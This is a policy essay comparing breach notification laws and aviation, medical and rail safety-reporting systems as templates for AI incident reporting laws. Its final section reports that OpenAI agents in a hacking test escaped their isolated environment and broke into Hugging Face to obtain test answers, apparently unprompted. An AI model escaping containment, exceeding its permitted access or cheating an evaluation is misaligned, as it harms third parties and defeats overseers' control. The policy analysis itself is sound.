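# Breach notification and safety-learning systems as models for AI incident reporting

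## What breach notification laws are meant to do and what they have achieved

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. An incident that caused no harm is a near miss. Legislators have begun to require AI developers to report some incidents. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, for example, cover "critical safety incidents" at the companies that build the most advanced models. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide whom a developer should tell when its system fails, and for what purpose.

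Reports of failures can serve safety learning, which means finding causes and preventing repeats. They can also serve accountability, which means holding an organisation responsible for a failure through penalties, damages or required corrections. A single report can do both, but its readers need different things from it. An engineer looking for a cause needs a frank technical account and may not care which company wrote it. A regulator deciding on a fine, or a customer deciding whether to leave, needs the company's name.

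People often compare AI incident reporting with breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell affected people, and often a regulator, when personal data it holds is exposed. The main alternative model is a safety-learning system like those in aviation and medicine. Breach laws have been in force in the United States since 2003. Each state wrote its own, so researchers can compare the results.

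### How a breach law works

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect the following year. Other states paid attention in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint announced a breach because the California law required it to. No other state required notice to individuals at the time, but many soon did, according to TeachPrivacy's *Data Breach Notification*. By 2018 all fifty states had one of these laws.

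The original California law, reproduced in Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), requires notification when an unauthorised person has acquired a resident's unencrypted personal information, or when the company reasonably believes so. Most states define personal information narrowly, as a name combined with something like a Social Security number or a bank account number. Florida and a few other states count unauthorised access to a database as a breach, even if no information is acquired.

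In most states the company then applies a risk-of-harm test, judging for itself whether the exposure is likely to hurt anyone. New Jersey, for instance, excuses a company from notification if it establishes that misuse of the data is not reasonably possible, writes down its reasoning, and keeps the document for five years. California has no such exemption.

If a company owes notice, the law limits how long it can take. California requires disclosure "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but allows time for police investigations and for working out how far the breach went. Other states set a fixed limit, commonly 45, 60 or 90 days. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies 72 hours to tell the regulator, but they need to tell individuals only when the breach puts those people at high risk.

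Companies must notify each affected resident under the law of the state where that person lives, so a retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' data has to write to them under California law. Many states also require notice to the attorney general, who usually enforces consumer law. Florida requires this within 30 days if a breach affects 500 or more residents. Massachusetts requires companies to give state officials a detailed description of the circumstances of a breach, but forbids them to tell customers how it occurred.

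Breach notification laws penalize companies for failing to notify. A careless company that reports on time has complied, though it may still face lawsuits or other regulators. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, list maximum civil penalties of $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, while many states specify no maximum. Some states also let individuals sue. The large sums come when attorneys general act together, as they did in the $148 million settlement over a breach at Uber.

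### Self-protection, reputation and information

Romanosky and colleagues quote two reasons that the California legislator Joe Simitian gave for the state's bill. A consumer who knows of the danger will be "equipped to protect himself physically and/or financially", and those who run databases will have an incentive to improve their security. Someone who receives a breach notice can cancel a card, change a password or freeze their credit report, which stops anyone from opening a new account in their name. The law creates the incentive through a reputational sanction, which is the harm a company suffers when its failure becomes public.

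The reputational half of this drew criticism early. Schwartz and Janger (2007), in *Notification of Data Security Breaches*, called the statutes' focus on it "incomplete". The theory depends on consumers avoiding firms with a bad security record and leaving them after a leak. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of the article, Schwartz and Janger expected such behavior to be "at best" erratic. Notification letters are vague, and people often have no dealings with the company that lost their data. People in a data broker's files, for example, didn't choose the broker and can't take their business elsewhere.

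Schwartz and Janger put more weight on mitigation, or limiting the harm after a leak, and they did not trust consumers to manage it alone. They proposed a "coordinated response agent", a body that would scrutinise firms' decisions about whether to notify, regulate the wording of notification letters and trigger protective measures automatically.

In *Optimizing Breach Notification*, Verstraete and Zarsky (2021) accept deterrence, mitigation, and respect for the autonomy of the people whose data leaked as aims. They also treat informing regulators and security experts as a primary aim, where earlier writers had considered it a side benefit. Pooled reports would let experts spot patterns in attacks and let regulators update their view of what reasonable security requires.

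These aims favour different designs. A law meant to embarrass companies should publicise the company's name and its carelessness, and a delay of a few weeks does little harm. A law meant to help individuals should get practical instructions to them quickly, and the letter could even omit the company's name. A law meant to inform experts should require reports that describe the vulnerability in detail and cover near misses as well as successful attacks, but the public need not see them. It might also include a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields those who report in good faith from some penalties or from some uses of the report. The aims conflict most over candour, because a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to decide that the law does not require it to report.

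Some existing laws do collect information that experts could use. Verstraete and Zarsky note that Massachusetts gathers detailed descriptions of breaches, though they could not tell what the state does with them, and that California has used accumulated breach reports to draw up general recommendations. The contrast with AI incident reporting is therefore one of emphasis, as its advocates mostly want regulators and the industry to learn from failures.

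### What the laws have achieved

Counting breaches is a poor way to judge these laws. A new law forces companies to reveal breaches they would have kept quiet, so the count can rise even while security improves. (Any AI reporting law will have the same problem.) Romanosky and colleagues therefore studied identity theft, using consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009.

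Researchers can estimate a law's effect by comparing the change in a state that adopted one with the change in a state that did not. In Kesari's example, identity theft reports between 2006 and 2007 fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had not. The difference between Colorado's fall of 3.5 and New Mexico's rise of 4.5 gives an estimated effect of eight fewer reports per 100,000. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti made the equivalent comparison for all the states at once, using a regression that controls for fixed differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. In a draft, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 5.7%; Kesari gives the figure in the version published in 2011 as about 6.1%.

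That is modest, but a much larger effect would be surprising, because thieves also get personal details from stolen post and rubbish, which breach laws don't address. In one set of Secret Service cases where researchers could trace the source, 26.5% of the identity thefts originated with firms, and a consumer survey put the share within businesses' control at 35%. By these estimates, even a law that ended every corporate breach would leave most identity theft unaffected.

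The effect disappears with a longer run of data. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) made the same kind of before-and-after comparison for 2005 to 2019, using breach records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, and identity theft and fraud figures from the FTC. It found no significant drop in the number of breaches or records lost, whether or not the law let consumers sue, and no lasting change in identity theft. It describes these results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data look good enough to rule out a sizeable effect.

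The finding on identity theft is harder to dismiss than the finding on breach numbers, which is open to the objection about counting. It also conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to, because Vaaler and Greenwood do find a significant decrease in the scale of identity theft between 2005 and 2010. It is plausible that the early laws helped somewhat and that the benefit then faded. Greenwood's explanation, in George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), is that a "general numbness" has blunted companies' fear of bad publicity. Another possibility, raised by Kesari, is that national companies applied the early states' rules everywhere, which left late adopters with little to gain. If so, comparisons between states understate the laws' combined effect.

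Both studies treat a breach law largely as one thing. Kesari separated the laws into provisions and estimated the effect of each on identity theft reports, using FTC data from 2000 to 2020. The method, synthetic control, compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it. The weights make the average match the state's record before adoption, and the difference between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

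| Provision | Change in identity theft reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline notice to affected people | −4.50 | −5.55% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −7.88 | −9.32% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.66 | −3.40% |
| Notice of encrypted data lost along with its key | −15.65 | −11.46% |
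| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.91% |

The article's introduction gives one rounded range, 3–5%, for the effects of baseline notice and private lawsuits. The percentages cannot be added to estimate the total effect of an ideal law, because some states enacted several provisions in one statute.

Requiring notice to a regulator is associated with a fall of nearly 10%. Kesari classes this provision as consumer mitigation, along with notice to credit agencies and time limits, and concludes that provisions of this type have the largest effects. Later in the article, Kesari allows that regulator notice may also act as a deterrent, because companies do not want to invite an investigation into their security. The method cannot separate mitigation from deterrence. The result does suggest that a report does more good when it reaches someone with the expertise and powers to act on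 it. Even a deterrent effect could come from fear of an official inquiry, without any customer hearing of the breach. There is some publicity, however, since the attorney general posts the notices online in six states.

Reports of identity theft rose by about 5% where companies had to disclose low-risk breaches as well (last row of the table). This is harder to reconcile with the idea that public shame drives companies to improve their security, which would predict a fall in identity theft or, at worst, no change. Kesari doubts that the extra disclosures caused thefts directly, and suggests instead that exempting low-risk breaches does some good. A company has to investigate a breach to claim the exemption, and the capacity to investigate may be associated with better security generally. Kesari thinks reputational harm alone is unlikely to work.

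The word "alone" matters there, as the encryption result shows. Most states excused companies from reporting the loss of encrypted data, reasonably assuming that a thief could not read it. Many of these laws did not address cases where the thief also took the decryption key, and some companies apparently treated those cases as exempt. States that closed the loophole saw the largest fall in the table. California's legislators expected the change to work mainly by getting companies to adopt encryption properly. An exemption like this is only worth having if disclosure hurts, so the fear of publicity probably has some effect. The effect seems to be larger when the law names a specific precaution that lets a company avoid publicity.

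These estimates are open to dispute because they count reports of identity theft, and many victims never report it. Kesari also acknowledges that Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff, using an ordinary regression on data up to 2015, reached opposite conclusions about risk-of-harm exemptions, encryption rules and time limits. But other evidence also suggests that the laws don't work mainly through reputation. A RAND survey that Verstraete and Zarsky cite found that just over 10% of people left a company after learning that it had exposed their data. Romanosky and colleagues report a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day of disclosure and the effect soon passed. Consumers are also not especially diligent about protecting themselves. By the estimates Kesari cites, between 9% and 30% accept the identity protection services that companies offer after a breach.

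### The case for public disclosure of AI incidents

A public report could be written for investors instead of customers, as *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The proposal builds on a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Companies disclose it on Form 8-K, which is for significant events that cannot wait for the next regular report. An event is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

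Strauss and colleagues want a matching item for AI incidents, and an annual section on how each company manages its AI. Companies would report incidents that have a meaningful effect on the business, whatever the technology involved. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. They argue that such disclosure disciplines companies, because investors reward good AI governance with cheaper capital and punish poor risk management, and that it gives auditors, insurers and researchers facts to work with. They think materiality is a better basis for regulation than technical thresholds for what a model can do, because courts and boards already understand the concept.

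Their evidence that companies will not volunteer the information is fairly persuasive. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. These were overwhelmingly about commercial deals and financial results, and rarely covered safety. Of the filings with enough text to classify, a language model marked 4,952 as positive in tone and 1,367 as negative.

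Strauss and colleagues also say the cybersecurity rule, backed by enforcement, "seems to have worked." They say disclosures have become more timely and comparable, and companies appear to devote more resources to the problem. This is evidence of better disclosure but not yet of fewer incidents, which is where the state breach laws fell short. The numbness that Greenwood describes among the public may matter less here, because investors and analysts have money at stake and read filings for a living.

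The scheme has gaps. As Strauss and colleagues point out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the proposal appeared, so the SEC's regular reporting rules did not cover them. They would change the law to make it harder for companies that raise such large sums to stay private. The materiality test is a more basic limit. A near miss that does not affect operations or earnings would probably not qualify, even if other developers could learn a lot from it. A severe injury to one person might not qualify either.

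Another argument for disclosure does not depend on markets. Companies have strong reasons not to disclose their failures, and as Kesari notes of data breaches, people who do not know about a failure cannot protect themselves. If a faulty model misprices a borrower's loan, she is in much the same position. A report that goes only to a regulator may help to fix the model, but she will keep paying the wrong rate unless somebody contacts her. Verstraete and Zarsky caution that notice is most useful when the recipient can do something effective, such as changing a password they had reused elsewhere. It does much less against discrimination or the distress of losing control over personal information. The borrower has a good claim to be told by this standard, because she can ask the lender to correct the error.

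## How aviation, medical and rail reporting systems learn from failures

To prevent a failure from being repeated, its details have to reach other organisations that could make the same mistake. Telling a borrower about a lender's faulty model doesn't protect the customers of another lender that builds a similar one. American aviation had no reliable way to share such details in December 1974, when the pilots of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on their way into Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

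The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had also heard about the United incident. It said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to an interview in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* with Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that followed. In 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme, which received no reports in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the regulator and suggested NASA, the space agency, which researches aviation but has no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. It has now received over 2 million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

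The failed first attempt suggests that people care a great deal about who receives their reports. Comparing it with the new system isn't a clean test, because the FAA's deputy administrator also pushed for strong immunity when the agencies were designing the new system.

### From a pilot's report to a corrected chart

*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021) describes a flight crew who found that their arrival chart showed an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of the correct 3,000. They had to reprogram the flight computer while descending into an unfamiliar airport. The plane landed safely, so this was a near miss at most, and the crew could easily have forgotten it.

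A crew in this position can file an ASRS report online or by post. The form includes an identification strip with the reporter's name and phone number. Two analysts read every report within three to five days, looking for hazards that need quick attention, and they can call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy. Until the strip is returned, the report is confidential, meaning that NASA knows who sent it but won't tell anyone. After that, the report is anonymous because NASA no longer knows who sent it.

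The analysts also combine reports from different people about the same event, and remove anything that could identify a person or a company. For example, they replace every airport's name with "ZZZ". This takes judgement, since an analyst who cuts too much will also remove the lesson. NASA's analysts have at least ten years' experience as pilots, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics.

In the chart case, the publisher replied that it had missed that altitude when it last revised the chart. It had already issued a change notice and would correct the chart within two weeks.

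Only a small share of reports lead to an alert like this. In 2020, when the pandemic had cut air traffic, ASRS issued 160 alerts and notices from 65,656 reports. Other reports supply material for a monthly newsletter with more than 32,000 subscribers or go into a searchable public online database. Connell estimated that about 7% of reports reach the database.

Pooling reports can reveal problems that no single pilot would recognise. After one pilot reported that the wings of a plane with added winglets oscillated in light turbulence, the FAA found about forty similar incidents and began a safety review. Reports can also reach people outside aviation who are able to fix the problem. When pilots over the California desert complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant's mirrors, ASRS issued an alert, the complaints reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually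 repositioned.

### What the FAA gives up

ASRS is an example of non-punitive reporting, which means reporting under a promise, within stated limits, that the report will not be used to punish the reporter. Suppose the crew had trusted the faulty chart, flown too low and broken a rule. The FAA might find out from another source, such as a controller. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it could still record a violation, but it would not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if:

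- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of filing. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and federal regulations bar the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement. The promise does not cover reports about crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on without removing names. Reports about crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

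The FAA gives up fairly little by granting this immunity. It can still punish recklessness and investigate anything it learns about from other sources, and it hears about honest mistakes that it would mostly never have discovered. People also report for reasons other than immunity. Connell said that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

The waiver protects individual workers such as pilots, mechanics and flight attendants, but it does not give airlines immunity for their own violations. Airlines and other regulated companies can report their own apparent violations to the FAA through a separate route, which FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) describes. Citing ASRS as a reason to shield AI companies therefore stretches the example, though there may be other reasons to shield them.

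The FAA warns that nobody verifies most ASRS reports and that many similar events go unreported, so the data are a poor guide to trends. ASRS therefore cannot show whether flying is getting safer, and NASA defends it mainly with examples like the chart and the mirrors. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought people would learn much more from studying the narratives carefully than from counting them. There are no statistical estimates for ASRS like those for breach laws, but the examples show the whole path from a report to a repair, which the breach studies could not.

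### The FDA's compulsory and mostly public system

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also collects reports of failures, but its system is very different because drug and device manufacturers must report to the agency that regulates them, which can act against their products. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), trace the system to public health disasters. In the 1930s an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and in response Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962 it also required them to report adverse reactions.

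Device makers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, but they have five working days if the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public. Drug makers have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Under FDA rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm, so a company can report before it has worked out what happened.

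Manufacturers must report medical device problems to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report them too, but most don't have to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year.

Even so, it misses many problems, because manufacturers can only report what they have been told, and busy doctors often tell nobody. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median underreporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. A legal duty on companies does not solve this, because most unreported reactions never reach them.

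The public can search much of the FDA's data, and outsiders have found problems there that the agency missed. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academics investigated reports of harm from cancer drugs and anticoagulants. The academics identified reactions that neither clinical trials nor routine monitoring had caught, and their work led to new warnings on drug labels.

For about two decades, the FDA also kept some device reports out of its public database. Its alternative summary reporting programme let makers of certain devices send periodic summaries of problems the agency considered well understood. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a hidden database. A surgeon who checked the public record would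 have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of 5.7 million incidents.

This is a real drawback of secrecy, but it isn't an argument against ASRS-style confidentiality, which hides who was involved while trying to publish what happened. The summary programme hid what happened from people choosing which product to use, even though their regulator knew. It is harder to decide whether a public report should identify the product. ASRS removed the make and model of aircraft from its database until 1995.

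### Why most railroads stayed out

If ASRS works because of its design, other industries should be able to copy it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried to do so with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began as a pilot in 2007 and became a full programme in 2014. NASA receives and de-identifies the reports, as it does for aviation. A team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors at each railroad then looks for causes and recommends changes.

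By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined the close call system, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit by Congress's investigative office. The agreements at those 23 covered about 23% of eligible workers, a much larger share than the 3% or so of railroads that had joined. But none of the seven largest freight railroads (Class I) took part.

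GAO asked 14 railroads why they did not take part. Ten said they already had internal reporting systems. Six objected to the protection from discipline, in some cases because they thought employees would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five complained about delay, since NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a de-identified report. Five doubted that the reports would stay confidential. A small railroad with few employees and few incidents can probably guess who wrote a report even after NASA de-identifies it.

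These answers point to C3RS's dependence on employers, which ASRS does not share. A pilot can write to NASA without the airline's permission, and it is the FAA that gives up a penalty. A railroad worker can use C3RS only if the employer has signed an agreement and given up some of its power to discipline staff. In return, the railroad generally shares the employee's protection from FRA enforcement, but most companies still weren't interested. The enrolment figure is therefore better evidence of whether companies will volunteer than of whether workers would report if they could.

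After a train derailed and released toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, Jefferies (2023), who headed the railroads' trade association, promised the Transportation Secretary that all seven Class I railroads would join the rail reporting system. Two and a half years later, most had not. BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started trials, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which also mentions studies finding roughly 20% fewer accidents at participating railroads. This is encouraging, but participation was voluntary, and the railroads that joined may already have been more serious about safety.

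Railroads can also struggle after they join a reporting system. FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) followed a planned one-year trial at three terminals of one large railroad. Employees were wary of the promises of confidentiality and protection, perhaps because the company had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Many reports contained too little detail for easy analysis. (GAO heard of one at another railroad that read only "I was speeding.") One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but did not propose a wider fix. Something similar happened on a larger scale at United in 1974.

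### Warnings near Reagan National

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB reported that helicopters and commercial planes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

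The warning signs were there for over three years and the FAA already had the data, but it restricted helicopter flights near the airport only after the crash. Connell said ASRS was created because people in aviation had to stop hearing "We knew this was going to happen".

Better protection for reporters would not have fixed this. NASA's independence helps it collect reports, but also means it can only alert others to a hazard and hope they respond. Correcting a chart is easy and nobody objects, but moving a helicopter route inconveniences the people who fly it, so a regulator needs someone whose job is to look at the pattern of reports and force a decision. An AI incident system would face the same problem whenever the remedy was expensive, such as withdrawing a popular model.

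### Whether AI could copy these systems

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries, including aviation, rail and medicine, to see what might carry over to AI. They break the design of a system into seven choices:

- whether it aims at safety learning or accountability;
- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- whether it covers only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards;
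- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who knows the reporter's identity; and
- what the recipient does next.

The first choice constrains most of the others. A voluntary system for learning will get few reports if they go to an agency that issues fines. Wei and Heim found that systems meant for both learning and enforcement are rare in practice, and suggest that a government wanting both may need more than one system. They also think near misses are too valuable to leave out. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed more than 99% of them.

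They describe ASRS as the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting, but they are unsure that AI incident reporting can follow its example, for five reasons, including the rail experience.

Competition is probably the most serious obstacle. AI developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, and an outside analyst may need that information to explain a failure. De-identification would also be difficult, as it was for the small railroads. Naming an aircraft type doesn't identify the pilot, because thousands of pilots fly the same type, but naming an AI model usually identifies its developer. A report that leaves out the model may be of little use to other people who rely on that model.

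The Aviation Safety Reporting System can hire retired pilots to read pilots' reports. General-purpose AI is used in many industries, so it is less obvious who should read reports about it. One report might describe a chatbot that gave bad advice in a hospital, and the next might describe the same model deleting a company's files.

The third difficulty is the lack of unions. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with unions, which Wei and Heim say hardly exist in the AI industry. The history of ASRS supports their concern, since the pilots' union refused to send reports to the FAA. Without unions, AI engineers would have nobody to negotiate protections for them or to vouch for the system.

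The FAA's voluntary programmes depend on a close relationship with airlines. A similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

Gailmard and colleagues are more optimistic about reporting than Wei and Heim. After studying 11 existing systems, they recommend requiring the main AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while letting users and businesses that build on the models report other problems voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and openly would get a safe harbour from punitive enforcement, unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Researchers and the public would have access to anonymised data.

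The proposal addresses some of these doubts better than others. A legal duty avoids the rail problem, at least for severe events, because a developer can't decline to join. To cover the range of industries, the proposal would use agencies that already have the expertise, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA and one in aviation to ASRS. That seems sensible for specialised products but helps less with a general chatbot whose failures appear in several industries at once, although Gailmard and colleagues suggest a central office or interagency team to coordinate. Public data would offer some protection against capture by letting outsiders check on a regulator that had grown too friendly with industry.

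The proposal from Gailmard and colleagues is weakest on near misses. They want the compulsory part to start narrow, partly so that poor reports don't swamp the agency, and this leaves most near misses to the voluntary part. They acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from underreporting even when they offer legal protection. They hope to attract companies with benefits such as pooled industry data and technical support, but the large railroads had access to shared safety information through C3RS and still preferred their own systems. Even a full set of reports would be hard to interpret without figures on how much people use each model. An agency that sees only ten failures can't tell whether they came from a thousand uses or a billion, which would call for very different responses.

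## Where the breach template fits AI incidents and where it fails

Breach laws send information about an incident to the people whose data leaked. ASRS passes it to other pilots and airlines, and FDA rules send it to a regulator that can act against the product. Legislators who wanted reports about AI incidents had few AI laws to copy. As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois settled on similar laws in 2026.

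### Duties, deadlines and penalties

Like breach laws, the AI laws combine a duty to report with a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keep the 24-hour rule but otherwise allow only 72 hours, starting when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. California's law took effect in January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois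 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), though Illinois delays some duties until 2028.

The duty to report covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Some breach laws let individuals sue, but only each state's attorney general can enforce the AI laws.

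The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

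| System | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Near misses | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US breach laws | Affected people, often a state regulator too | Exposure of personal data | No unreasonable delay, or a fixed number of days, depending on the state | Varies; letters are often vague | Generally excluded | Victims know; some states post notices online |
| ASRS | NASA | Any safety concern (voluntary) | None, but 10 days to qualify for the penalty waiver | Full narrative; analysts may call | Included | Names removed; some reports published |
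| FDA (device makers) | FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | Account of the problem, even if the cause is unknown | Some malfunctions | Mostly public |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Four categories of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Only some cases of deception by a model | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary |
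| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same four categories | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same four categories | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Same as California | Same as California |
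| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | No undue delay; 5 or 15 days under the code of practice | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Generally excluded | No routine duty to share lessons with industry |

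The state AI laws differ most from breach laws in who receives the report. Developers report to a government office, and the laws do not require them to tell the people their models harmed. The public cannot request the reports either, because all three states exempt the reports from public records laws. California's legislators explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Instead, each state's office will produce an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

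These laws therefore make little use of the reputational sanction. That may be reasonable, since Kesari found that notice to a regulator was associated with a larger fall in identity theft than notice to individuals. But a regulator can help only if it has enough information and the power to act. A developer can satisfy the state AI laws with a one-paragraph report. California's emergency office may forward the report to the federal government or another agency but isn't required to.

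### The Hugging Face intrusion under each model

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. No human seems to have told them to do this. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

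Several groups could have used information about this incident. Hugging Face had to secure its systems, and other developers running similar tests had to know how the agents got out. Governments had to judge whether the incident came from a badly built test environment or was a sign of something more worrying.

A breach law would have served other developers poorly, because it puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) says the rules apply to any company that experiences a breach. Hugging Face would have had to notify its users if the agents took personal information about them. Test answers don't count as personal information, so if the agents took nothing else, nobody would have had to send a notice. OpenAI would have had no duty in either case, unless personal data it held had also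 leaked. Yet OpenAI had the facts that other developers needed, such as how its test environment had failed.

A system like ASRS would have collected better information. An OpenAI engineer could have described the escape in confidence, and analysts could have called with questions and warned other developers to check their own test environments. Hugging Face would have gained less, because the warning would not have named OpenAI. The engineer's protection would also have been uncertain. ASRS does not protect reports of crimes, and Merken and Scarcella think prosecutors could use existing computer-crime laws against a company that recklessly let its AI system commit an offence.

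Under a rule like the FDA's, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the same malfunction could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, even though no one was injured in July. OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers was unlikely to lead to injury. If it did have to report, though, other developers and the public could probably have read the report and seen which company's model was involved.

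The state AI laws are harder to apply. They share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the first three do not cover the intrusion:

1. *Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.* Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The intrusion injured nobody.
2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but this one did nowhere near enough damage.
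3. *Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.* OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but again there was no injury.
4. *Deception by a model against its developer.* The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

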